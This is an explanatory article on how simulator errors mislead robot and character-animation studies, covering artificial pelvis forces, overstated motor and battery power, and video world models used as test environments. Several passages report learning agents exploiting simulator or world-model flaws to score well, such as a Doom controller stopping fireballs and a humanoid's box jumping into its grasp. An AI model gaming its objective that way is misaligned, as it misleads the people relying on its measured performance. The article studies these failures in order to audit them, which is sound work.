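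Randomising friction, masses and other parameters can make an exploit less reliable, but it doesn't remove an error that is present at every setting. Lupu and colleagues suggest learning directly on the robot, which avoids simulator errors altogether. Their robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, reaching 2 to 4 cm/s with the simpler of two methods. Learning on the robot is practical for a small machine with oversized motors and joints that can't collide with one another, but much less practical for a heavy arm that works near people.

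Unintended solutions also arise on real hardware. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved physical circuits to generate a steady signal, and one earned a nearly perfect score. Dharna and colleagues recount that it had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit broke no physical law, but it depended on the room in which the researchers had tested it.

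## Simulated people supported by artificial forces

The seekers that rode boxes in OpenAI's game moved with a force that nothing in the scene supplied, and their designers hadn't intended this. Researchers who simulate people often add such a force on purpose, applying it to the figure's pelvis, because the figure tends to fall over without it.

Most of these figures copy recorded human motion. Cameras record how a person's joints move, and a policy earns reward for keeping a simulated body close to the recording. Animators want the movement itself, but clinicians and engineers are more interested in the forces, such as the torque in a knee, which cameras can't measure. Even if the figure gets through the recording without falling, its forces may differ from the real person's.

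### Why the figure falls

A simulated person has motors at the joints but none at the pelvis. A hip motor can swing the leg, but it pushes equally and oppositely on the leg and pelvis, so it can't change the body's total momentum. Only gravity and contacts can do that. *ImpedanceMimic* (Jammot and Özdil, 2026) explains that a recorded motion therefore fixes the total force the ground has to supply at each moment. The ground can push on the feet but not pull them, friction limits the sideways force, and the force has to act somewhere under the sole.

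The real person stayed within these limits, but the simulated one has a different body. Yuan and Kitani (2020), in *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis*, call this difference the dynamics mismatch. Their simulated person had 20 rigid parts, while a real body has hundreds of bones and muscles. They built it from the skeleton of one person in a motion-capture database and had it copy recordings of several other people.

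Small differences between the model's body and the dancer's can make a pose impossible to hold. Suppose a 70 kg dancer balances on the ball of one foot, and the model's centre of mass in the same pose is 5 cm further forward than hers. Gravity then tips the model forwards with a torque of 34 newton-metres. If the ball of the foot extends only 3 cm in front of the dancer's balance point, the floor can counter at most 21 newton-metres, and the model falls forwards. The policy could lean the model back a little, but then it would no longer be copying the pose.

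### Residual Force Control

Yuan and Kitani's remedy adds one term to the equation of motion. In the notation used earlier, with the contact forces written out separately, it becomes:

$$M\ddot q + c + G = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \tau \end{bmatrix} + \sum_i J_{v_i}^{\mathsf T} h_i + \sum_j J_{e_j}^{\mathsf T}\, \xi_j$$

The zero is the motor force on the pelvis, which has six coordinates (three for position and three for rotation) and no motors. The joint torques are $\tau$, and the contact forces, mostly from the floor, are $h_i$. The last sum is new and adds extra forces $\xi_j$, each acting at a point $e_j$ on the body. At every step, the policy outputs these forces and points along with its joint commands.

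This explicit form shows where each force acts, but the designer has to decide how many forces there are and which body parts they act on. The second form avoids that choice by replacing the zero with a vector $\eta_r$ of three forces and three moments on the pelvis, the root from which all the model's other parts branch. The joint motors can already produce whatever effect the extra forces would have had at the joints, so only the six pelvis numbers remain.

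Yuan and Kitani applied forces to the body instead of moving it directly to its recorded position. Moving it directly could push a foot through the floor, but with forces, the engine still computes contacts as usual.

To discourage the policy from using the force when it doesn't need to, they added a bonus to the reward. For the root form it is

$$w_{\text{reg}}\, \exp\!\left(-k_r \lVert \eta_r \rVert^2\right)$$

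The policy receives the full bonus when it uses no extra force, and the bonus shrinks toward zero as the force grows. Once $k_r \lVert \eta_r \rVert^2$ reaches 4, only 2% of the bonus is left, so doubling the force barely reduces the reward further. The bonus therefore helps remove small, unnecessary forces but does little to limit large ones. A firm limit would require clipping the force.

The extra force improved the imitation. On eight clips of ballet and acrobatics, with three training runs for each, figures trained with either form of the force learned faster and ended with higher scores than those trained with DeepMimic, an earlier method without it. DeepMimic couldn't reproduce the ballet at all. The scores measure only how closely the figure copied the clips, and don't account for the size of the extra force. That is reasonable for animation, but it leaves open how much of the motion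 the figure could have performed without the force.

The force helped less with everyday movement. In a test where the system had to predict and perform the next two seconds of a person's motion, removing the force raised the average joint-angle error by about 4%, compared with 24% for removing the part of the method that bases joint commands on the predicted pose.

Yuan and Kitani's figures could also sit down when the simulation contained no chair. If a 70 kg figure sits still with a fifth of its weight on its feet, the artificial force must support the other 550 newtons. This force does no work, so it doesn't show up in an energy account, but it can be detected by comparing the floor's upward push with the figure's weight.

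Yuan and Kitani restrict the method to uses such as animation and pose estimation, since no real robot can produce an external force on itself. They do not present it as a model of real dynamics. They also suggest that designers could use the size of the force to work out how to improve the model.

### A stand-in for canes, walkers and therapists

There are cases in which a figure without any extra force would be less realistic. Cotton (2025), in *KinTwin*, trained a policy on 34 hours of recordings from 467 people, most of whom had trouble moving, for example after a stroke or an amputation. Many leaned on a cane, a crutch or a walker, or a therapist held them, and some tests involved getting up from a chair. The simulation contained none of these supports. Cotton therefore gave the policy a force and moment on the pelvis, with a penalty for using them. (The published formula has the penalty's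 sign reversed, which would reward the force, but the text makes clear that this isn't the intention.)

The policy failed to complete 15 of 397 recordings (3.8%) of people who were not in its training data. A version trained without the pelvis force failed on 61.2%. Part of that gap may be due to training time, since that version was still improving when training stopped.

On a walkway that detects footsteps, the force also made most measures of walking more accurate:

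| Average or typical error | With pelvis force | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis position | 42 mm | 430 mm |
| Joint angles | 0.65° | 1.49° |
| Time when the foot lands | 80 ms | 185 ms |
| Time when the foot lifts | 71 ms | 41 ms |
| Stride length | 20 mm | 179 mm |

The pelvis and joint figures cover all the recordings, while the other three figures cover only the 79 recordings made on the walkway. The walkway detects when and where a foot lands, so the agreement is only weak evidence of how hard the simulated feet pushed.

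A force on the pelvis can be a decent substitute for a cane when studying the legs. If it matches the cane's total force and moment, and the forces under the feet match the real ones, the hip, knee and ankle torques will be correct. The torques in the arm that holds the cane will still be wrong, because nothing presses on the hand in the simulation.

Motion alone doesn't show how much weight the cane carried, because the policy can divide the total outside force between the feet and the pelvis in many ways. If the real cane took 10% of a patient's weight and the pelvis force takes 25%, the simulated figure can still move in exactly the same way, but its legs carry too little. The penalty pushes the policy towards smaller pelvis forces, but the smallest force that works may not be the force the cane supplied. Measuring that force would require a cane with a force sensor.

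The same pelvis force also compensates for errors in the model's masses and in the recording, so nobody can tell from its size how much of it represents the therapist and how much is a correction. The force also isn't always strong enough. Several of the 15 failures came from a wheelchair user. The simulation had no wheelchair, and the force didn't reliably hold the simulated person up in a sitting position.

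### How hard the invisible hand pushes

Jammot and Özdil measured the artificial force in SimPoE, a method that reconstructs a person's movement from video by controlling a simulated figure. The force acts on the figure's root body. Yuan's thesis, *Unified Simulation, Perception, and Generation of Human Behavior* (2022), describes the resulting motion as accurate and "physically-plausible".

SimPoE's code isn't public, so Jammot and Özdil wrote their own version from the published description. They gave it recorded joint angles instead of video and trained it for 2 billion steps, twenty times as many as the original. They also used the reward from their own method, ImpedanceMimic, which rewards matching measured floor forces but doesn't penalise the root force. The original SimPoE may therefore have used a different amount of root force. Jammot and Özdil also had an interest in the outcome,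 since ImpedanceMimic is a competing method that doesn't use a root force.

They measured the root force on new recordings of people who were also in the training set. The first three columns give its average size as a percentage of body weight, and the last three give its share of the total force on the body in each direction.

| Activity | Vertical | Sideways | Forward or back | Share, vertical | Share, sideways | Share, forward or back |
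|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 1% | 86% | 46% |
| Walking | 10.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 8% | 64% | 57% |
| Running | 12.5% | 19.1% | 22.4% | 11% | 76% | 69% |
| Jumping | 9.7% | 13.0% | 10.9% | 9% | 63% | 56% |

The feet still carried nearly all of the weight, but the root supplied more than half of the horizontal force in most cases. A walking person stays balanced from side to side largely by where the feet land and how they push, and here the artificial force at the root did much of the balancing. The 86% for standing is only about 54 newtons for a 70 kg person, because standing still requires very little horizontal force.

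The root also applied moments, which turn the body. During walking, the moment tipping the figure forwards or backwards averaged 0.55 newton-metres per kilogram. Gravity would produce the same moment if the figure's centre of mass shifted by about 6 cm, slightly more than in the dancer example.

When Jammot and Özdil removed the root force, the simulated figure fell more often. It completed 96.4% of the recorded time before its pelvis dropped below 40 cm with the force, and 84.8% without it. On activities missing from its training, the share completed dropped from 93.0% to 55.8%, and for walking it was only 27.1%. So the force wasn't essential for most familiar movements, but the policy depended on it heavily for new ones.

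### Airborne frames

Apart from air drag, only gravity should act on a runner while both feet are off the ground. The centre of mass must accelerate downwards at 9.8 m/s² and keep its horizontal speed, and the body must keep its angular momentum, like the simulated astronaut in the engine tests.

That makes flight the easiest time to detect an artificial force. When a foot is on the floor, an unexpected acceleration could come from the floor, friction or the root, and an auditor needs a log of all the forces to tell them apart. In flight, it could only come from the root, so anyone who has the figure's masses and motion can check for it without access to the simulator.

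In 99% of airborne frames in SimPoE's running, the root force exceeded 10% of body weight, its moment exceeded 1 newton-metre per kilogram, or both. For jumping, the figure was 97%.

Air drag is too small to explain these forces. At 3 m/s, with a typical drag area of about half a square metre, drag on a runner is roughly 3 newtons, less than half a percent of a 70 kg person's weight. The average forward or backward root force in running was about 154 newtons. If that force acted in one direction while the runner was airborne for 0.1 seconds, it would change their speed by 0.22 m/s.

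The airborne test also works on programs that predict forces without simulating a body. GaitDynamics is a neural network that estimates the force under each foot directly from joint angles. Jammot and Özdil compared its predictions with measurements from force plates, which are scales built into the floor. During jumps by people who weren't in its training data, GaitDynamics predicted a force on the ground in 39% of the frames in which both feet were in the air. ImpedanceMimic did so in 17%, but its simulated feet were touching the simulated floor in those frames, so its error was one of timing. GaitDynamics nevertheless matched the force plates better overall, which shows that a good average match with measured forces doesn't rule out physically impossible forces at particular moments.

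### Up to 115 watts of free power

The force in the table becomes easier to judge as power. A 70 kg person weighs 687 newtons, and 12% of that is 82 newtons. If this force pushes forwards while the person walks at 1.4 m/s, it supplies

$$0.12 \times 70 \times 9.81 \times 1.4 \approx 115\ \text{W}$$

The same power would lift the person by 17 cm every second, about the height of one stair.

The table probably gives average sizes regardless of direction. It lists the vertical force in walking as 10.3% of body weight on average, but Jammot and Özdil report that the average is within 1.5% of zero when upward and downward pushes cancel. If the table does ignore direction, 115 watts is an upper bound on the power from the forward force. If the forward force also changes direction, it sometimes adds energy and sometimes removes it, so its net power could be close to zero.

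Even then, the legs may have had an easier job. A walker's muscles have to speed the body up and slow it down again within every stride, and a root force that does part of both relieves them twice. To keep these gains and losses from cancelling, an auditor can add up the positive and the negative work separately. The power at each moment is

$$P = \mathbf F \cdot \mathbf v + \mathbf M \cdot \boldsymbol\omega$$

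where $\mathbf F$ and $\mathbf M$ are the root force and moment, $\mathbf v$ is the velocity of the pelvis and $\boldsymbol\omega$ its rate of turning. Like the movement force in hide-and-seek, the root force escapes the energy account if the auditor lists it among the motors, so it needs its own line.

### Residuals in biomechanics

Biomechanics laboratories deal with a similar force, but they treat it as an error to reduce. In a typical study, cameras record a person's motion while force plates measure the force from the floor. The two records never agree exactly, because the markers on the skin slip and the body model's masses are estimates. The force and moment on the pelvis that would make the two records agree are called residuals.

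OpenSim, a widely used program for simulating muscles and skeletons, has a procedure called residual reduction. It adjusts the model's mass distribution and slightly changes the recorded motion so that the measured floor force accounts for more of the movement. The researcher can then check how much residual is left and how far the motion had to change.

When the floor force is measured, the residual has a definite value and can help to find the fault. For example, if the model is 5% too heavy, a steady upward residual of about 5% of its weight will appear. Jammot and Özdil used the pelvis residual to estimate body weight for people without a recording of quiet standing.

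In SimPoE and KinTwin, the simulation computes the floor force, so the policy can rely less on force from the feet and more on the root force without any visible change in the motion. A small root force is therefore weaker evidence of a good model than a small residual in a laboratory study with force plates. The 10% threshold that Jammot and Özdil used for airborne frames is only for counting, and doesn't mean that a root force of 9% is acceptable.

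### Wrong forces without a root force

Removing the root force doesn't guarantee that the remaining forces are right. ImpedanceMimic has no root force, and it completed 96.9% of the recorded time for people in its training set, so a root force isn't necessary for walking, running, standing, jumping, bending or stepping sideways. Its motion is dynamics-consistent, meaning that motors, gravity and simulated contacts produce all of it. But when a person stands on two feet, many ways of dividing the weight between the feet produce the same motion.

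In Jammot and Özdil's comparison of control methods, the policy that copied the standing pose most accurately did not have the highest correlation with measured foot forces. A policy that commanded joint angles through springs of fixed stiffness copied the pose to within 1.3 degrees, but its vertical foot forces had a correlation of only 0.36 with the measured ones. A policy that commanded torques directly was less accurate in pose, at 2.3 degrees, but its force correlation was 0.64. ImpedanceMimic, which adjusts the stiffness and damping of each joint as it moves, had the best pose, at 1.1 degrees, and a force correlation of 0.56.

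They also retrained each type of policy without a reward for matching measured forces. In every case, the figure copied the motion more closely, but its vertical forces became less accurate. Close imitation is therefore poor evidence that the forces are accurate, with or without a root force.

### Using such a figure in a safety study

A hidden root force is especially misleading in a study of falls. Suppose a researcher shoves the simulated 70 kg walker with 100 newtons for a fifth of a second and counts how often it falls. The shove adds 20 newton-seconds of momentum. A root force of 82 newtons in the opposite direction cancels that in about a quarter of a second, without the walker taking a step to recover. The study would then overestimate how steady people are.

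Switching the force off doesn't give the true fall rate either. Without it, KinTwin's figure failed on 61.2% of recordings, but the real patients had got through those movements, usually with help. The figure falls too rarely with the force, but may fall too often without it because its body doesn't match the patient's and the cane is missing. Cotton hopes that better movement analysis will help detect fall risk early. KinTwin might contribute by showing how a patient's joints move or how steps differ between left and right. Its 3.8% failure rate measures how well the policy copies recordings, not the patient's chance of falling.

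A root force can make an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer to move, look more effective than it is. If a simulated wearer's legs supply 40 watts less with the device switched on, but the root force supplies 40 watts more, the device may have achieved nothing. The researcher has to compare the work done by both the legs and the root with the device on and off. The benefit is credible only if the reduction in the legs' work is clearly larger than the change at the root. Engineers who use the simulated torques to choose motors may also pick ones that are too weak, because the simulated legs need less torque than real ones when the root carries part of the load.

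Some conclusions remain valid even when a simulation uses a root force. The figure's joint angles are usable if they match the recording. Researchers can also report that a set of joint torques, together with a root force of a stated size, reproduces the movement. To claim that a person would stay upright, or that a device reduces the load on a knee, they would need measured forces from real people doing the same movement, including the force in any cane or handrail they used.

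## A four-legged robot limited by its motors and battery

Unlike the root force on a simulated person, which has no real source, a simulated motor represents a real one, but it may deliver more power than the real motor can. The energy account then includes the excess as ordinary motor work. This error matters most for robots that run or jump, because they need nearly all the power their motors and battery can supply.

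### What a torque cap and a speed cap leave out

Simulators often limit a motor with a maximum torque and a separate maximum speed. If a joint's limits are 100 N·m and 20 radians per second, the simulated joint can reach both at once and deliver 100 × 20 = 2,000 watts.

A real electric motor can't do this, because it also works as a generator. As it turns, it produces a voltage that opposes the battery, and only the voltage left over drives current through the windings. The torque is proportional to that current. For a simple motor with battery voltage $V$, winding resistance $R$ and motor constant $k$, the largest torque at speed $\omega$ is

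$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{k\,(V - k\omega)}{R}$$

The torque a motor can produce falls in a straight line from its maximum at standstill to zero at top speed. A motor with a maximum torque of 100 N·m and a top speed of 20 radians per second delivers its peak power of 500 watts at half of each, 50 N·m and 10 radians per second.

The mechanical energy account balances at both 2,000 and 500 watts because the motor's work is an input to it. An electrical account shows the error, because the motor would need twice the battery's voltage to produce 100 N·m at 20 radians per second. Half of that voltage would cancel the voltage the motor generates, and half would push the current through the windings. The motor would draw 4,000 watts and turn 2,000 of them into heat. Even at its true peak output of 500 watts, it draws 1,000 watts.

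The two caps leave out other effects too. A battery's voltage sags when the motors draw a large current. In the equation above, a 30% drop in voltage lowers both the standstill torque and the top speed by 30%, which roughly halves the peak power. The motor windings heat up, and the robot shuts down if they get too hot. Gear friction reduces the torque that reaches the joint, and the motor responds to a command after a delay, typically several milliseconds.

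Overly strong simulated motors can make a safety test too strict or too lenient, depending on the claim being tested. They make it too strict if the claim is that an arm never exceeds a safe speed, because the simulated arm can speed up more than the real one. A test of whether a legged robot catches itself after a shove becomes dangerously lenient, because the simulated leg may reach its next foothold in time when the real leg would not.

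### How Spot reached 5.2 metres per second

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot weighs 34 kg, and the company's *Spot Specifications* gives its top speed as 1.6 m/s. Miller, Yu and colleagues at the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory in Massachusetts, made it run more than three times as fast with a policy trained in simulation (*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, 2025).

When the researchers ran their first policies on the real robot, the motors produced less torque than expected, the legs swung more slowly and the joints overshot their targets. They suspected joint friction and the limits on torque and speed, so they fitted eight simulator parameters to data from the robot. Two were for friction, one for the hips and one for the knees, and the other six described how much torque was available at each speed.

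The researchers compared the distributions of joint positions, joint velocities and policy commands in simulation with those on the real robot. They couldn't replay a run in the simulator and compare the two paths, because small errors build up over time and Spot's sensors don't directly measure everything needed to start the simulation in the same state, such as the height of the body. One of their two measures, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly how far the simulated values would have to move to match the real ones.

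The fitting went as follows:

1. They ran the first policy on the robot with four sequences of speed commands, five times each.
2. They gave many simulated robots the same commands and scored how closely the simulated data resembled the real data.
3. A search program called CMA-ES tried 10 sets of parameters at a time, for 100 rounds, and moved towards the sets with better scores.
4. They trained a new policy with the best parameters and ran it on the robot.

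The fitted knee can produce 97 N·m at speeds up to 9.5 radians per second. Above that speed, its torque falls, reaching zero at 25 radians per second. If the fall is linear, the knee's peak power is about 980 watts, whereas separate caps on torque and speed at the same limits would allow 2,430 watts. The hips kept a flat torque cap, so the simulation may still have overstated their power at high speed.

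The new policy raised the real robot's top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. The fitting may not account for all of this 1.4 m/s increase, since the researchers also made small changes to the reward. The first policy had already more than doubled Boston Dynamics' figure, which is a rating for normal use, not a physical limit.

It isn't clear whether the motors or the battery stopped Spot from running faster. In runs at up to 4 m/s, under both the old and new policies, the real robot had trouble producing enough negative knee torque while the leg swung, which slowed the swing. Miller and colleagues attribute this to limits on power distribution, which their simulator left out. That points to the electrical supply, but they don't say which part was responsible or whether it also set the top speed. Training may also have limited the speed, because the policy never received a command above 5.5 m/s.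 The RAI Institute's announcement, *Spot Speeds Up* (2025), gives the speed but doesn't say which component limited it. A log of battery voltage and current during the fastest run would help settle the question.

### An energy account that starts at the battery

The battery clearly limited another four-legged robot, the 53 kg ANYmal. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained a running policy for it. ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation, but the real robot peaked near 3 m/s, where the battery current hit its limit of 32 amperes.

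Limits on individual joints can't prevent this kind of error. Each of ANYmal's 12 joints can produce up to 89 N·m and turn at up to 8.5 radians per second. If a simulator enforces only these two caps, the joints together can deliver 9,100 watts, but the battery supplies only about 1,500 watts (48 volts at 32 amperes). No gait pushes every joint to both caps at once, but any gait that uses more than about a sixth of the 9,100 watts exceeds the supply.

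An electrical account adds up what the whole robot draws. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured one on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 16 kg:

$$P_{\text{battery}} = P_{\text{idle}} + \sum_j k_j\,\tau_j^2\,\bigl[1 + 0.0039\,(T_j - 25)\bigr] + \sum_j \tau_j\,\dot q_j$$

The first term is the 44 watts that the electronics use when the robot is at rest. The second is heat in the windings, which grows with the square of the torque $\tau_j$ and rises slightly with the motor temperature $T_j$, in degrees Celsius. The last is mechanical work. In the data used for the fit, the sum was typically within 1.4 watts of the measured battery power when the robot stood and within 3.4 watts when it walked.

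The heat term includes energy that the mechanical account omits. A Go2 thigh motor holding 10 N·m without moving does no mechanical work but dissipates about 49 watts as heat.

An auditor can calculate the same sum from a log of simulated torques and speeds, then check whether it ever exceeds the voltage times the largest current the battery allows. The heat coefficients $k_j$ have to come from measurements on the real robot. The auditor also needs to know what share of the energy returns to the battery when a joint brakes. Ségas and colleagues assume 100% for the Go2, but Bjelonic and colleagues use 30% for two of their robots and 0% for ANYmal. If the assumed share is too high, the auditor will underestimate what the battery has to supply.

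### Motor models learned or fitted from data

Researchers can train a neural network to imitate the motor instead of writing equations for each missing effect. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a small network to predict a joint's torque from the recent history of its velocities and position errors. Its predictions were nearly perfect on data held back from training. A model of an ideal motor, which produces any commanded torque without delay, predicted the same data poorly.

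Such a network needs torque measurements to learn from, and many robots have no torque sensors. Its inputs also cover only one joint, so they don't include the battery voltage or the current the other joints are drawing. The network can learn how torque falls with speed under the conditions in its training data, but it can't predict a further loss of torque when all the legs push at once.

Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a physical model instead, using only joint positions. They hung the robot in the air, moved its legs for about 20 seconds and fitted 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot (7.5 milliseconds for ANYmal). When they told ANYmal to walk at 1 m/s, a policy trained with this model and one trained with a learned network both managed about 0.85 m/s. A policy trained without any motor model failed within about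 3 seconds and a crane had to catch the robot, so motor errors can matter even at walking speed.

But this model still overestimated ANYmal's running speed by about a third. Legs that swing freely in the air probably draw too little current to reveal the battery's limit. The researchers also tested a single motor, but they powered it with four car batteries to imitate a perfect voltage source, so that test could not show any effect of the robot's own battery either. They list electrical limits as future work.

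*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses commanded positions and measured joint angles and velocities, and adjusts the motor parameters by tracing the error back through the simulator's calculations. It needs no sensors for torque, current or voltage, which makes it cheap to use, but the electrical side can't be checked directly against the data.

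More detail about the motor can pay off at high speed. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, trained a 36.5 kg robot called BlackPanther2 to sprint. They found that the straight torque-speed line is too generous for a fast motor. The current that produces torque also induces a second voltage, $v_d$, which grows with speed and current. It combines with the voltage that drives the torque, $v_q$, like the two short sides of a right triangle:

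$$v_d^2 + v_q^2 \le V_{\text{limit}}^2$$

As $v_d$ grows, less voltage remains for $v_q$, so the torque falls sooner than the straight line predicts. The researchers trained policies with three motor models and tested them in MuJoCo under limits they call realistic.

| Motor model used in training | Top speed in the test simulation |
|---|---|
| Separate caps on torque and speed | 11.0 m/s |
| Straight torque-speed line | 11.7 m/s |
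| Refined limit | 12.4 m/s |

The policy trained with the loosest motor limits was the slowest in the test. It had learned to rely on torque that the motor couldn't produce, much as agents learn to exploit other errors in a simulator. When the test simulation clipped that torque, the robot lacked power and pitched back and forth.

The test simulation probably used the refined limit, which would have biased the comparison towards the policy trained with it. Tao and colleagues didn't run the other two policies on the real robot, but the policy trained with the refined limit reached 11.65 m/s outdoors, 6% below its speed in simulation. They list three earlier robots or methods with shortfalls of between 9% and 39%. The 9% shortfall was for a robot called Hound, whose training also restricted torque to what the motor could produce at each speed.

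### Training with a battery that sags and motors that heat up

Jumping puts a sudden load on the battery. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and drop down. Without a model of battery sag, the jump drew so much current that the supply voltage fell too low to keep the robot running (a brownout).

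The researchers then added a simple battery to the simulator. Its voltage moves towards

$$V = 51 - 0.0375 \sum_j |\tau_j|$$

with a lag of 0.1 seconds, and never falls below 30 volts. The simulator scales each motor's standstill torque and top speed by the current voltage divided by 51. On the real robot, the joints delivered up to 2,110 watts of mechanical power in the jump while the voltage dropped to 34.7. By the simulator's rule, each motor's peak power at that voltage is only 46% of its normal value.

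With the battery model and a penalty for low voltage, the robot never browned out again, and it completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 trials. The researchers added both, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The battery model is also crude because it calculates the voltage sag from torque alone, although a motor draws more power when it turns fast than when it holds the same torque at rest. Ongan and colleagues tuned the model to logs of real jumps, so it may be less accurate for other movements.

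Drones have a similar problem. Some flight controllers raise the motor command as the battery voltage falls to keep the thrust steady, but this works only until the command reaches its maximum. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) includes the voltage drop, this correction and its limit in the training simulator.

Motors heat up too slowly for most simulated tests to reveal overheating. On the Go2, 10 extra watts of heat in a motor raise its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. Miller and colleagues' training runs for Spot lasted at most 20 seconds. Ten thousand runs of that length add up to 56 hours of walking, but if each starts with cool motors, none will show a motor overheating.

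Ségas and colleagues tested a Go2 walking at 1 m/s with 5 kg on its back. With an ordinary learned policy, the robot walked in a crouch, overheated and shut down after 19 minutes. They then trained another policy with a penalty on the temperatures that the hottest motors would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. The simulator can predict these temperatures from about a second of torques and joint speeds, so training doesn't have to run until the motors overheat. With the new policy, the robot walked upright for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and drew 142 watts instead of 244.

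The prediction depends on a model of how heat moves between the motors, the body and the air. Its average error was below 1 °C on 21 recordings that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, some from a second robot. The researchers had to measure the battery power as well as the temperatures, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and rate of heat loss in the model leaves the temperatures unchanged. When they fitted the model to temperatures alone, it gave an idle power of 18 watts instead of the measured 44.

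### What randomising the simulator can cover

Developers usually deal with errors in a simulator by randomising quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength. In each training run, the simulator draws their values from a range, and the policy has to work across that range. If the real value lies within it, the developer doesn't need to know the value exactly.

Randomisation works when the simulator models a quantity but has the wrong value for it. Miller and colleagues varied the static friction between the feet and the ground from 0.3 to 1.0 and the body's mass by up to 2.5 kg either way. The real Spot then ran across plexiglass covered in soapy water and recovered from slips and from hitting the ground with a knee. They didn't test a policy trained with fixed friction on the same surface, so we don't know how much the randomisation helped.

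Randomisation can't directly add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the simulator picks a random torque cap between 80 and 100 N·m for the joint in the first example. Every simulated motor still has its full torque at every speed, so none of them behaves like the real one. A developer could avoid the impossible combinations of torque and speed with caps of 50 N·m and 10 radians per second, which fit under the straight line. But the policy would then never learn to use the motor's full torque at low speed or to move the joint faster than 10 radians per second.

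Battery sag is harder to imitate because it depends on what the robot is doing. Randomly weakening a motor for the whole run doesn't reproduce the way a real battery sags just when the robot jumps. After adding sag to the simulator, Ongan and colleagues could also randomise its strength, from half to one and a half times the fitted value.

The Go2 provides the clearest evidence from hardware. The policy that overheated after 19 minutes had trained with random payloads of up to 5 kg, so the load in the test was within the range it had trained on. The robot could carry the weight, but its training hadn't included heat. ANYmal and Spot are weaker evidence. They show that a missing electrical limit matters, but their developers didn't randomise the motor limits, so these cases don't test whether randomisation could have made up for the missing limit.

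Tao and colleagues warn that too much randomisation lowers the best performance a policy can reach, since the policy has to work for weak motors as well as strong ones. Bjelonic and colleagues stopped randomising the robot's dynamics once they had fitted them, and ANYmal then used 32% less energy per kilogram per metre than an earlier version of the robot. Because the robot had also changed, the policy may not account for the whole reduction.

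Developers can combine the two approaches. In a review of its work in 2025, the RAI Institute reports that it trained a jumping, two-wheeled robot with random masses, friction and motor constants, and also modelled the power system from motor torque to battery voltage. The institute says these measures made the sim-to-real gap much smaller but gives no figures.

To find out which effects are still missing from the simulation, a developer can run the most demanding movement on the real robot and record the battery voltage, the current and the motor temperatures. If the simulated robot completes the movement but the real one falls short, these records can show whether the voltage dropped, the current reached its limit or a motor overheated.

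## Video models used as test environments for robots

The checks on Spot and the Go2 need torques, joint speeds and voltages. An ordinary simulator can log at least the torques and speeds, but some developers now test policies in world models that contain none of these quantities. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. In robotics it is often a video model, which predicts the images the robot's cameras would show.

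Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, describe how such a test runs. The world model starts from a real image of the scene. The policy looks at the image and chooses its actions, and the world model generates the next $H$ images:

$$\hat o_{t+1:t+H} \sim M_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $o$ stands for the images so far, $s$ for the state of the robot, $a$ for the actions and $l$ for the written instruction. The policy responds to the generated images, and the loop repeats until the task ends. A person or another neural network then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

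$M_\theta$ denotes the network, not the inertia in the equation of motion. None of the network's learned weights is the mass of a cup or the friction of a table, and it computes no contact forces. An auditor therefore has no force log to calculate an energy account from, and can check only the motion in the images.

Testing robots in video models is attractive because it saves labor. Ma and colleagues cite one evaluation on real robots that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs. A physics engine avoids most of that work, but somebody has to model every object, which is hard for cloth and liquids. A video model needs little more than a photograph of the scene.

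### A controller that put out fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game, a version of Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second took those numbers and the agent's action, and learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A very small controller then learned to survive in this predicted world.

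In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and others that made fireballs vanish as they formed, but neither works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the predictions are wrong in situations unlike those in the recordings, and that a controller can easily reach such situations. Their controller could also read the prediction network's internal memory, which made exploits easier to find.

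Adding randomness made the simulation harder to exploit. The network predicts a range of possible next states, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from that range.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned world | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

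Random play scores about 210 in the actual game. At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost perfectly in the learned world and did slightly worse than random play in the real one. In this case it didn't need an exploit, because the monsters in the learned world never shot, whatever the controller did. A developer who saw only the scores from the learned world would have picked one of the two worst controllers. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the best temperature only by testing in the actual game.

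Rob policies can also exploit errors in world models. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that was supposed to grasp and lift a box. In the world model, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of the result to correct the model. This is a sensible way to correct a model when the worst outcome is a missed box, but it could injure someone if the model is wrong about a robot pressing on a person's arm.

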